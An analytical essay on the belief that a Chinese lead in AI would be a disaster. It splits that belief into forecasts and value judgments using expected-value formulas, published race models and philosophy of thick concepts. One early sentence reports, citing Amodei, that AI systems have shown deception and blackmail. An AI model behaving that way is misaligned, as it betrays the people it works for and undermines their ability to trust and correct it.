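# The factual predictions behind the fear that a rival state will win the AI race

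## What people mean by a disastrous AI victory

American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) in the world, and Chinese companies come second. Politicians, executives and researchers in the United States often describe this competition as a race, and many of them believe a Chinese victory would be a disaster. That belief combines factual predictions, such as the claim that a lead in AI would let the Chinese government dictate terms to other countries, with value judgments, such as the claim that living under those terms would be terrible. People seldom state the two separately. The belief matters because the worse a rival's victory looks, the more risk of an AI accident a government will accept to stay ahead.

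### The technology at stake

The strongest version of the fear concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has built it. Many writers mean something a little less extreme, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, gives a fuller description of what he calls "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work by itself on tasks lasting weeks, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be one or two years away or considerably further.

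An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its makers or operators intend. Alignment is hard to achieve because companies train AI systems on examples and rewards and cannot directly write the behavior they want. Amodei compares the process to growing something, and notes that AI systems have already shown deception and blackmail. Alignment in this sense is closer to obedience than to goodness, since an aligned AI controlled by a dictator would do what the dictator wanted.

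The fear of a rival's AI comes in two versions. In one, the AI escapes the rival's control, and the rival has won very little. In the other, the AI obeys, and the outcome depends on what the rival's leaders want. The more confident someone is in one version, the less likely they can consistently think the other is.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every other state. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a country three years behind the leader in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, Biden administration officials worried increasingly about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, while Washington policy circles came to believe that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and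 that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance.

### What counts as winning

President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", which does not define winning. People who talk about the race mean at least four different things by winning it.

- Reaching some capability first, such as AGI. A country could win in this sense by a week, and the week might change nothing.
- Holding a lead of a certain length. Anthropic, for example, wants the United States and its allies to be one to two years ahead.
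- Controlling the market. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack".
- Dominating other states. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote of the risk that China "wins global dominance".

These meanings lead to opposite policies on chip exports. Someone who wants market share has a reason to sell American chips to China, so that Chinese developers keep depending on them. Transformer reports that David Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia have both made similar arguments. Someone who wants the US to reach AGI first has a reason to withhold the chips. Amodei compares selling them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the casings.

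The ambiguity about what counts as winning also makes the fear look better supported than it is. The fact that China is gaining customers for its models is weak evidence that it will dominate other countries, because a country can buy foreign software for decades and keep its independence. The word "disaster" would fit a stronger kind of win, in which a competing state reaches very powerful AI first and gains a lasting lead from it.

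Beijing may not be trying to do this. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for AI, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest Five-Year Plan has one cautious phrase about exploring paths to general AI. But published plans are poor evidence of secret ones, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they are aiming for AGI.

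### Where the two states stand

On the most careful measures, the United States is ahead by a little more than half a year. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data through December 2025. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a more recent figure of six and a half months. On cybersecurity skills, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best model anyone can download, the Chinese GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

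These figures are based on model release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

Other estimates put the two countries closer together. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 on one test against 83.4 for Anthropic. A 3% gap on a single test doesn't show how many months behind DeepSeek is, and the analysts warn that such rankings shift fast. An expert interviewed in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks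 of AI* (2026) called the American lead "narrow and fragile". In the newest report, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote on 27 November that the lead is growing and could reach nine months.

The American lead could grow because of chips, which give American laboratories roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. According to an Institute for Progress estimate that ChinaTalk uses, this difference alone should put China about 13 months behind. Chinese companies recover about half of that gap by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The evidence behind the estimate is thin, but if it is right, ending distillation would leave the United States 13 or 14 months ahead.

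Whether China or the United States leads the AI market depends on the measure. Tom's Hardware reports that seven of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese. But closed models, most of them American, took 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025, and 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

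### The judgment in its holders' words

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to spread the fear with his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" (quoted in Transformer). Amodei writes that the Chinese Communist Party has "the clearest path to the AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said in the committee's *We Must Do Both* that after a Chinese win AI would be "a tool for global surveillance and control". In an earlier committee statement, *Will AI's Future be American?*, he foresaw an order "where freedom is eclipsed by state-run surveillance and coercion".

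Each of these phrases contains a prediction, such as global surveillance, that will turn out to be true or false. But words like "nightmare" and "eclipsed" also express a judgment of the outcome, so a listener who doubts the prediction can seem to be defending the outcome.

The most developed statement of the view is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). It argues that computing power is the main ingredient of advanced AI and that American export controls keep the best chips out of China. According to the paper, Chinese laboratories stay close anyway by smuggling chips or renting them abroad and by distilling American models. It argues that if Washington closed these channels, democracies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would let them set the rules for AI. If Washington did nothing, Chinese models would stay close behind, and Beijing could make up the difference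 by putting AI to use faster at home and selling it more cheaply abroad.

Here are some of the paper's main claims, sorted by kind.

| Anthropic's claim | Kind | What a doubter would have to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The political systems where the best AI originates "will shape the rules and norms" for it | Prediction | That rules follow the leading producer |
| Powerful AI may free authoritarian rulers from their need for human enforcers | Prediction | That machines could replace the police and informers |
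| A neck-and-neck race would make companies less careful about safety | Prediction | That rivalry, more than something else, sets the level of care |
| Action now may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months | Prediction, conditional on policy | That controls work as well as Anthropic expects |
| "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment" | Value judgment | That democratic leadership is better |
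| If repressive regimes set the frontier, the transition is "less likely to go well" | Both | The forecast, or the standard for going well |
| A CCP lead is "among the greatest threats to a successful transition" | Both | The forecast, or the meaning of success |

The paper's case that second place would be a disaster depends mostly on its predictions. Few of its American readers will dispute that democracies make better leaders, but that claim alone would not show that second place is a disaster if the forecasts were wrong. The forecasts are hedged with "may" and "likely" and have no probabilities attached. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories that it wants Washington to restrain, which doesn't make its forecasts false but is a reason to check them.

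In announcing the paper, Anthropic describes the bad scenario as China catching up "and even overtaking America", and calls the result an "authoritarian triumph". But in the paper's own account of 2028, Chinese models are still a few months behind. The gap in model quality is roughly the same as in 2026, and the harm comes from faster adoption, cheap exports and stronger hacking. Anthropic also rejects the idea that the race has a finish line. The paper never describes a rival winning in the strong sense, although readers could easily come away thinking it does.

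### The government and the people it rules

Anthropic directs its argument at the CCP and says it does not seek to undermine the Chinese people's interests. Amodei thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression and that they have no voice in what their government does.

The separation matters because it divides the feared harm into domination of other countries, which requires a lead over them, and repression at home, which does not. Amodei accepts that several powers could each have powerful AI, with none able to overpower the others, and still repress their own populations. He thinks such repression may even be the default outcome within China. If so, an American victory would not by itself protect the Chinese people from it. It would help them only if the United States used its lead to change how China is governed, and whether it would do so, and with what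 result, is a further prediction. Amodei also ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of dangerous actors, which includes AI companies too.

### The fear seen from Beijing

Chinese officials have their own account of an American victory. In September 2026 Amodei said in another essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger", and he called for continued limits on chip sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to contain China, and that the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering". Guo also argued that exclusive blocs would hold back innovation, especially in developing countries, according to Khaama Press' *China warns against AI "fearmongering," says rivalry threatens global AI governance*.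 In a separate dispute, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry" after American security agencies warned that Chinese developers were maliciously distilling American models, the Los Angeles Times reports.

Taken at face value, this is a fear of exclusion. Nobody quoted there predicts that an American superintelligence would rule China. But officials have an incentive to sound reasonable when they speak to the foreign press, so their not mentioning this outcome is weak evidence about what they privately expect. Chinese specialists can be blunter. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun".

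A Chinese official who feared something worse than exclusion could cite American writing. According to Transformer, Amodei described a strategy in 2024 in which authoritarian countries would either become liberal democracies in exchange for AI's economic benefits or face a superior military. In his 2026 essay, he wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Even someone who supports this aim can see why the CCP would see an American win as a threat. This doesn't establish whether ordinary Chinese people have the same reason to be afraid.

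Strip out the evaluations, and the judgment that a rival's win would be a disaster rests on five predictions, each of which can be put to the United States as well as to China:

1. The winner would be able to dominate other states, and would do it.
2. The winner would fail to control the AI it built, or would be likelier to fail than the other side.
3. The winning regime would use AI to make its hold on power harder to end, perhaps for good.
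4. The winner would keep the gains from AI for itself.
5. The winner's values would not improve, even if its leaders and citizens were well informed and reasoned carefully about them.

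## How one judgment divides into probabilities and values

The judgment that a Chinese victory would be a disaster combines forecasts with values, and anyone who holds it can write it out as a sum that shows the two separately. Two people can disagree about whether to race because they differ on either one, even if they agree completely on the other.

### A number for the rival's win

Suppose human extinction has a value of 0 and a safe win by one's own side has a value of 1, where "safe" means that the winner keeps control of its AI. Let v be the value of a safe win by the rival on the same scale. For someone who doesn't care which country wins, v is 1. For someone who thinks Chinese domination would be exactly as bad as extinction, v is 0, and for someone who thinks it would be worse, v is negative.

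Nobody knows what a victorious rival would do, so v has to be an average. List the ways its win could turn out, give each one a probability p and a value u, multiply, and add:

v = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

The p's are predictions and the u's are value judgments. Here is an example with three outcomes and made-up values. In the liberalizing outcome, worth 0.9, the winning regime comes to allow more political competition, free speech and legal limits on its own power. In the entrenched outcome, worth 0.6, the regime makes itself much harder to remove, but most people live tolerable lives. The brutal outcome is worth −0.2, slightly worse than extinction. Someone who gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 gets v = 0.27 + 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.53.

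Four of the five predictions listed at the end of the previous section affect v. For instance, a regime that can't dominate other countries can't impose a brutal outcome on them, so doubting its power to dominate lowers the probability of that outcome for most of the world. The prediction about losing control of the AI doesn't affect v, because v covers only safe wins.

The 1 at the top of the scale is also an average, since one's own government could use its victory badly. A reader commenting on *China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that an American victory would put democracy in control, and expects control to go to whoever held power at that moment. If an American comes to share this worry and lowers the value of an American win by a fifth, the same Chinese win is worth 0.53 out of 0.8, so v rises to 0.66 even though the person's opinion of China hasn't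 changed.

### Racing or holding back

To see what v does to a decision, three more numbers are necessary: r1, the risk of an AI catastrophe if one's country races; r2, the risk if it holds back; and w, the chance that it wins if it races. Then

- racing is worth (1 − r1)[w + (1 − w)v]
- holding back is worth (1 − r2)v

A catastrophe counts as 0 in both lines. If the country races and avoids catastrophe, it either wins, which is worth 1, or loses, which is worth v. If it holds back, the rival wins unless there is a catastrophe.

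Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0, the country's own win is worth 1, and a rival's win is worth v. Racing carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and if catastrophe is avoided, the country wins 70% of the time. Holding back carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and the rival wins otherwise. Racing is then worth 0.49 + 0.21v and holding back is worth 0.9v, so the two are equal when v is about 0.71. For a person whose v is 0.53, racing is the better choice (0.60 against 0.48), even though it triples the risk of catastrophe.

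The break-even point depends on the other three numbers. If racing adds no risk, so that r1 equals r2, the break-even point rises to 1, and anyone who even slightly prefers their own side to win should race. So in this formula, the case for holding back depends entirely on racing being more dangerous. If the risk from racing were 50% instead of 30%, the break-even point would fall to 0.47, and the person with a v of 0.53 would hold back.

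*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a military example of the same reasoning. Leaders might accept a 10% chance of human extinction from automated weapons if the alternative were a 99% chance of losing a war. The paper's explanation is that people at war often see the conflict as existential, but the gamble can be worth taking even if they don't. Suppose victory is worth 1, extinction 0 and a lost war v, and the weapons would guarantee victory unless they caused extinction. Taking the gamble is then worth 0.9 and refusing it is worth 0.01 + 0.99v, so a leader should take it whenever v is less than about 0.9. That includes a leader who thinks defeat would be regrettable but nowhere near as bad as extinction.

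An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the calculation changes when the two countries are roughly level, because each then has to take the possibility of losing seriously. In the formula, cutting the chance of winning, w, from 0.7 to 0.5 lowers the break-even point only from 0.71 to 0.64, so the person with a v of 0.53 would still race. Being level matters more for the article's recommendation that both countries agree to cancel the race, because racing is then less attractive to both.

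The formula does not include that option. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a table of four outcomes, in which each of two countries either races or doesn't. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do, and 0 if only the other races. Only the order of the numbers matters. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper rejects this model of the race.

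The formula compares two of those four cells, the one where both countries race and the one where only the rival does. The table ranks racing above standing aside, 2 to 0, but with the numbers used here that ranking holds only for someone whose v is below 0.71. So anyone who draws up the table has already taken a position on how bad the rival's win would be. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calculates the payoffs from the values of winning, losing and doom, and from the chance of aligning the AI. Under assumptions its author considers plausible, the game resembles a nuclear standoff in which each side would rather not strike if the other refrains, but would rather strike first than be struck.

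In such a game, much depends on whether the other side will race, but even knowing that it will doesn't settle whether to race too. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates without knowing whether each horse holds treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't conclude that hurrying is wise just because the others are doing it.

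### Changing the forecasts, changing the values

Three people, Anna, Ben and Clara, face the same risks and the same chance of winning. Anna has the numbers already given. Ben shares Anna's values but thinks a victorious Chinese government would probably liberalize. Clara shares Anna's forecasts but doesn't mind a regime that nobody can remove, provided people under it live decently, so she rates the entrenched outcome at 1.0.

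| | Probabilities (liberalizing, entrenched, brutal) | Values (same order) | v | Racing | Holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.6, −0.2 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Ben | 0.6, 0.37, 0.03 | 0.9, 0.6, −0.2 | 0.756 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Clara | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.9, 1.0, −0.2 | 0.73 | 0.643 | 0.657 |

Anna races, while Ben and Clara hold back. Ben differs from Anna only in his forecasts, and Clara only in her values. Someone who knew only that both hold back couldn't tell whose forecasts differed from Anna's and whose values did.

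Clara's position is odder than Ben's. To get past the break-even point by changing only this value, she has to rate the entrenched outcome above 0.96, higher than the outcome in which the regime liberalizes. A loyal member of the CCP might do that, but few Americans would. Ben also had to move a long way, doubling the chance of liberalization and cutting the chance of brutality from 20% to 3%. This example doesn't show that forecasts matter more than values, because the result depends on the numbers chosen.

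Extreme values can outweigh small probabilities. Suppose Ben keeps his optimistic forecasts but, after considering how long a brutal regime might last, decides that such a future would be much worse than extinction. Once he rates it below about −1.7, he should race, although he still thinks it has only a 3% chance of happening.

*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does a similar exercise in earnest. Its author predicts, perhaps to Anna's surprise, that a CCP that nobody could overthrow might relax its everyday repression somewhat, because it would have less to fear from protest. The author is far from confident of this, and notes that entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control. On balance, the author tentatively expects the average person's welfare under such a regime to be fairly high.

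This assessment takes a broadly utilitarian view, which judges a future by how well the beings in it live. The author acknowledges that someone who valued diversity, democracy or human rights for their own sake would find the same future considerably worse. They could keep every probability p in the sum and lower several of the values u.

The author still prefers an American lead, partly because moral progress seems more likely in a liberal society and the difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be astronomical. If a safe American win had a decent chance of leading to the excellent future, the 1 at the top of the scale would represent enormous value. A tolerable Chinese-led future might then be worth 0.01 even if everybody in it lived well, so someone could call it a disaster without predicting that anyone would suffer.

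### Enmity

Mathematical models of the race often take the result of the sum as given. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team that succeeds gets 1, and an AI disaster gives everyone 0. A team that sees another team succeed gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others, so e = 1 − v. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster. The model doesn't cover enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

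The rest of the model shows how enmity makes teams careless. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then works safely with probability s. When μ is small, differences in capability matter little, and lowering safety is a good way to win.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting another team win is worth s × e to it. But with n equal teams it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

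s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone.

Suppose this model has two teams and μ = 0.5. If both teams have Anna's v, their enmity is 0.47, they choose a safety level of 0.53, and the chance of disaster is 47%. The chance is about 7% with Clara's v and zero with Ben's. So valuing the other side's victory less makes racing look better and also makes the race more dangerous. The formula earlier in this section leaves out the added danger because it keeps r1 fixed whatever v is.

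A lead can offset some of the danger. When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is halved, the team can be equally careful with half the lead.

The name "enmity" is misleading because it suggests hostility, which Anna doesn't need to feel. She may wish the Chinese people well and simply expect their government to entrench itself. Another person could reach the same 0.47 by predicting a mild future and strongly disliking it. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Trust would help with Anna, whose fear comes from a forecast, while agreeing on common aims might help with someone who dislikes the other side's values. But e alone isn't enough to choose between the two remedies.

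### A model with the numbers filled in

niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, went further than most people who argue about this and put a number on everything. The writer, who publishes under a pseudonym, built a Monte Carlo model, which means a program that draws random values for each uncertain quantity many times and averages the results. The subject is transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution.

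The model gives extinction a value of 0 and gives 1 to transformative AI built by an international consortium under no time pressure. An American win is therefore slightly below 1. These are the average inputs:

| Who builds it first | Risk of AI catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, with the United States holding back | 15% | 0.85 |
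| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 |

The model determines the winner by drawing an arrival date for each country. The American median is around 2037, and the Chinese distribution has the same shape but starts one year later. Racing had an average value of 0.754 and not racing 0.722, which surprised niplav.

If the United States holds back, the value is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.722. If there is a race, an American win is worth 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 and a Chinese win 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The race's average value of 0.754 therefore implies that the United States wins about 53% of the time. That is surprisingly low for a country with a head start. The two dates are drawn separately from very wide distributions, so a one-year lead has little effect on who wins.

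The model also implies that the overall risk of catastrophe is about 14.7% in a race, against 15% if the United States holds back. Racing adds no danger because the model treats a Chinese project as riskier than an American one and assumes that China always builds first if the United States holds back. In the earlier formula, equal risks put the break-even point at 1, so it isn't surprising that the model favors racing. Anyone who thinks that racing makes a catastrophe much more likely has a reason to reject this result, whatever they think of niplav's views on China.

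Small changes reverse the conclusion that racing is better. Without a race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.85, so holding back beats racing if 0.85 × the value of a Chinese-led world exceeds 0.754. This happens once that value rises from the original 0.85 to above about 0.89. A person could make that change by forecasting a slightly gentler Chinese government, or by minding an authoritarian one slightly less. Lowering the risk of catastrophe without a race from 15% to 11% would also reverse the conclusion, and that is purely a change of forecast. Other changes strengthen the case for racing. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning, racing would be worth 0.81, and holding back would be better only if a Chinese-led world without a race had a value above about 0.96, which is more than the 0.95 that the model gives to an American win.

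niplav's reasons for the high value of a Chinese win are a mixture of both kinds. One is a forecast about the United States, a 35% chance that the people in charge of its AI ignore the public and take power for themselves. Another is the thought that which country gains power at an important moment may not matter much in the long run. There is also a pure value judgment, that niplav would not give up a tenth of a lifetime to avoid living as people do in China.

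The model also covers a different way of holding back, where the United States tries to persuade China to join the consortium. This is worth 0.748 with a 10% chance of success, slightly less than racing, and 0.774 with a 20% chance. Interpolation gives a break-even chance of roughly 13%. This is lower than niplav's headline figure of 20%, which is the only one of the two tested chances that beat racing.

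### Objections

All of these calculations treat the rival as one actor with one character. A Chinese victory would be the work of companies, ministries and a leader who will eventually have a successor, and the probabilities might differ greatly depending on which of them held power at the time. The sum can include separate outcomes for each case, but a person who writes down one probability for "China liberalizes" has probably not thought about each one.

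Treating China as a single actor also makes it easy to assume that it will press ahead whatever the United States does. The simple formula and niplav's model both assume that China builds the AI first if the United States holds back. But the United States might stay ahead even at a slower pace, or China might slow down as well. If the United States still had a 30% chance of winning after holding back, then for Anna holding back would be worth 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.53) = 0.604, against 0.601 for racing. She would narrowly favor holding back without changing any of her views about China. I think the assumption that holding back means losing is the most serious defect of the simple formula.

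The choice of extinction as the zero point matters little in itself, because other scales can be converted to this one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) values a safe win at 1 and a safe loss at 1 − W, and gives losing control of the AI a cost C that can be larger than the benefit of winning. If that cost equals the benefit of winning, a safe loss worth 0.42 on the paper's scale is the same as a v of 0.71. W can't exceed 1, so with the same cost v can't fall below 0.5, which is barely low enough for Anna's opinion. A bigger problem is that people disagree about how bad extinction would be, and niplav is "anxiously uncertain" whether futures with transformative AI are better than extinction at all. A catastrophe also needn't mean extinction, since people might survive under an AI that they no longer controlled.

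The simple formula also leaves out war, one of three dangers of racing that Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The other two, which the formula covers, are that the rival wins anyway and that humanity loses control of the AI. For Anna, a war as bad as extinction would cancel the advantage of racing if its probability were about 21%, and a milder war would have to be more likely.

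niplav made up the model's inputs, as everyone else who has supplied numbers for this question has done, including the numbers for Anna, Ben and Clara. The model uses a 10% risk from an American project, although niplav's own estimate is about 55%. The gap between 0.754 and 0.722 is much smaller than the plausible error in almost any input, so nobody can use the model to decide whether to race. But a critic can name the input they reject and see how much difference it makes, which is hard to do with a phrase like "authoritarian nightmare".

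niplav drew the values of the different futures from normal distributions, the symmetrical bell curves. One of the characters in the essay, which takes the form of a dialogue, calls this choice "questionable at best" and prefers lognormal curves. The shape has no effect on the comparison as long as the averages stay the same, because the model draws the risks and the values independently, and the average of a product is then the product of the averages. But thinking about the shape might change someone's averages. A lognormal curve never goes below zero, so it leaves out every future worse than extinction. niplav's normal curve puts about 5% of Chinese race victories below zero, but almost none below −1. A person who thought there was a 1% chance of a future at −10 would have to lower the average by about 0.11, nearly three times the change that reverses niplav's result.

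## Telling a factual disagreement from a disagreement about values

Anna, Ben and Clara wrote their probabilities and values in separate columns, but politicians' speeches and votes mix the two. A senator who calls a Chinese victory a disaster and votes for chip controls may think a terrible outcome is likely, or may think it is unlikely but so terrible that it is worth guarding against.

### Words that describe and condemn

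The philosopher Bernard Williams called ideas such as cruelty and courage "thick concepts" because they both describe and evaluate. Thin concepts such as "bad" and "wrong" evaluate but describe very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of selfishness. An act can be bad for many reasons, but it is selfish only if the person put themselves ahead of others. Williams thought the use of thick concepts is both "guided by the world", because the facts determine whether they apply, and "action-guiding", because they often give someone a reason to act.

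"Tyranny" is thick in this sense. A government has to rule in certain ways to be a tyranny, and calling it one implies that there is reason to oppose it. "Disaster" is thinner. A listener learns only that the speaker expects something very bad, which could be secret police in foreign capitals, lost export markets or human extinction.

Some philosophers have argued that condemnation can follow from a factual description. Philippa Foot claimed that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offense by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If rude things are bad in some way, a value judgment follows from a fact. By the same reasoning, a government that holds no elections and ignores its courts is a tyranny and therefore bad.

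The common reply, modeled on one by R. M. Hare, uses a word whose values the listener rejects. By the same logic, an overt sexual display is "lewd", yet many people agree that a display is overtly sexual and see nothing to condemn. A loyal member of the Chinese Communist Party could likewise agree that China has no competitive national elections and think the country is better off for it.

Hilary Putnam doubted that anyone could fully separate the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept. In a passage from *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* quoted in the Mises Institute's *Mises Review*, he argues that nobody can state the descriptive meaning of "cruel" "without using the word 'cruel' or a synonym". If he is right, "tyranny" probably has no neutral definition either.

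People can test a prediction of tyranny without agreeing on what tyranny is. Someone who makes this prediction can say whether they expect the winner to jail its critics or cancel other countries' elections, and others can check whether these things happen. Values still affect what people choose to check. If two people agree on every item and still disagree about whether to call it tyranny, they may have different values, or they may both have left out a relevant fact.

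### What a choice reveals

People can use words loosely, so economists prefer to infer beliefs from choices. But a choice reveals only probability times value. Suppose one legislator thinks a rival state has a 0.2 chance of winning the AI race and that its victory would do 50 units of harm, while another puts the chance at 0.1 and the harm at 100. Both expect 10 units of harm, so both will support a measure that would prevent the victory if its drawbacks amount to less than 10 units, and oppose it if they amount to more. Their votes can't show that they disagree about how likely the victory is and how bad it would be.

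Suppose one legislator puts the chance of a rival's victory at 0.2 and the harm from it at 50, while another puts the chance at 0.1 and the harm at 100. Their votes on a policy that halves the chance won't reveal these differences, because the policy is worth 5 to each of them. Their difference in values would show only if something led them to the same probability. If a report convinced both that the chance was 0.3, preventing the victory would be worth 15 to the first and 30 to the second.

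Betting has a related defect, which decision theorists call the problem of state-dependent utility. If someone would rather win $100 if it rains than if it doesn't, we can conclude that they think rain is more likely, but only if $100 is worth the same to them in both cases.

In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines an expert on the politics of a remote country who believes that a particular candidate will win an election there. She also thinks his victory would be an irreversible disaster, after which no payoff would matter to her. She therefore gains nothing by betting on him, and anyone who bases a forecast on her bets will expect him to lose. An American official who thought that China was likely to win the AI race, and that this would be ruinous, would have the same reason not to bet on it.

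Less extreme attitudes distort bets too. Baccelli's main example is a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In one version he thinks the chances are even, but if she dies he will enjoy everything, including money, half as much. He would therefore rather win $100 if she survives than if she dies. A theorist who assumed that money was worth the same to him either way would infer from his bets that he put her chance of survival at two in three.

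Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the probability a theorist infers from a person's bets depends on which prizes the theorist assumes are worth the same to that person in different circumstances. In their example, Mr. Smith's bets are consistent with two different probabilities that his wife will live. The probability is two in three if $100 is worth the same to him whether or not she lives, and one in two if $100 with her alive is worth the same as $200 without her.

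Choices can sometimes reveal more about a person's beliefs and values if the probabilities change for a known reason. The economist Drèze describes a sailor who wants to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. The sailor might cross safely, suffer minor damage or lose his mast. Bets alone can't separate how likely he thinks each outcome is from how much he minds it. But he could also take on a volunteer crew, which would make losing the mast less likely, or wait for tomorrow's forecast. A theorist can separate the two by comparing his preferences across these options.

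This works because the sailor accepts the probabilities the weather office gives him. No office provides accepted probabilities for how a victorious superpower would behave, and Drèze thinks his conditions will fail in many situations, perhaps most.

### Asking conditional questions

A simple way to tell a factual disagreement from one about values is to ask people what they would think if they knew whether a particular prediction was true. For example, someone who fears a Chinese victory could be asked, "If you learned that the regime would hold free elections within 30 years, would you still call its victory a disaster?" Someone who says no is mainly worried that the regime would entrench itself, so evidence about entrenchment could change their mind.

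A person who says yes might expect terrible things to happen during the 30 years, or expect China to dominate other countries however it chose its own leaders. Both are also predictions, so the questioner can ask about them in turn. If the person still calls the win a disaster after assuming that every prediction turns out in the regime's favor, the remaining objection is probably a value judgment, such as the view that Americans should not come second.

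The question should also apply to one's own country. An American who wants the United States to win could say whether they would still want that if they learned that the US government would never hold another free election after winning.

Similarly, if Ben and Clara each rated a future in which the regime had certainly entrenched itself, their ratings would show that only Clara's values differ from Anna's.

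Karni and Schmeidler's solution to the problem of state-dependent utility, which Baccelli explains, is a formal version of this. They would ask Mr. Smith to compare lotteries over outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". They fix the chance of success in each lottery, so his answer depends only on what he values, not on how likely he thinks the surgery is to succeed. A theorist can then divide these values out of his ordinary bets to recover his beliefs.

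The drawback is that Mr. Smith can never act on these preferences, because he can't choose his beliefs about the operation. So nobody can check his answers against his behavior, and a politician who wants to sound tough can say anything.

Conditional questions also convey information that the questioner didn't intend. Someone asked to suppose that the regime will hold free elections will probably also assume that it is gentler in other ways. The questioner can prevent this by specifying the other facts, but each added fact makes the imagined world stranger.

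### Dividing the work between experts and officials

A government can also have different people estimate the probabilities of outcomes and judge how good or bad those outcomes would be. Drèze mentions the common view that a medical decision should reflect the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utility. Similarly, intelligence analysts and scholars of China could estimate how likely various consequences of a rival's win are, while elected officials judge how much each consequence matters.

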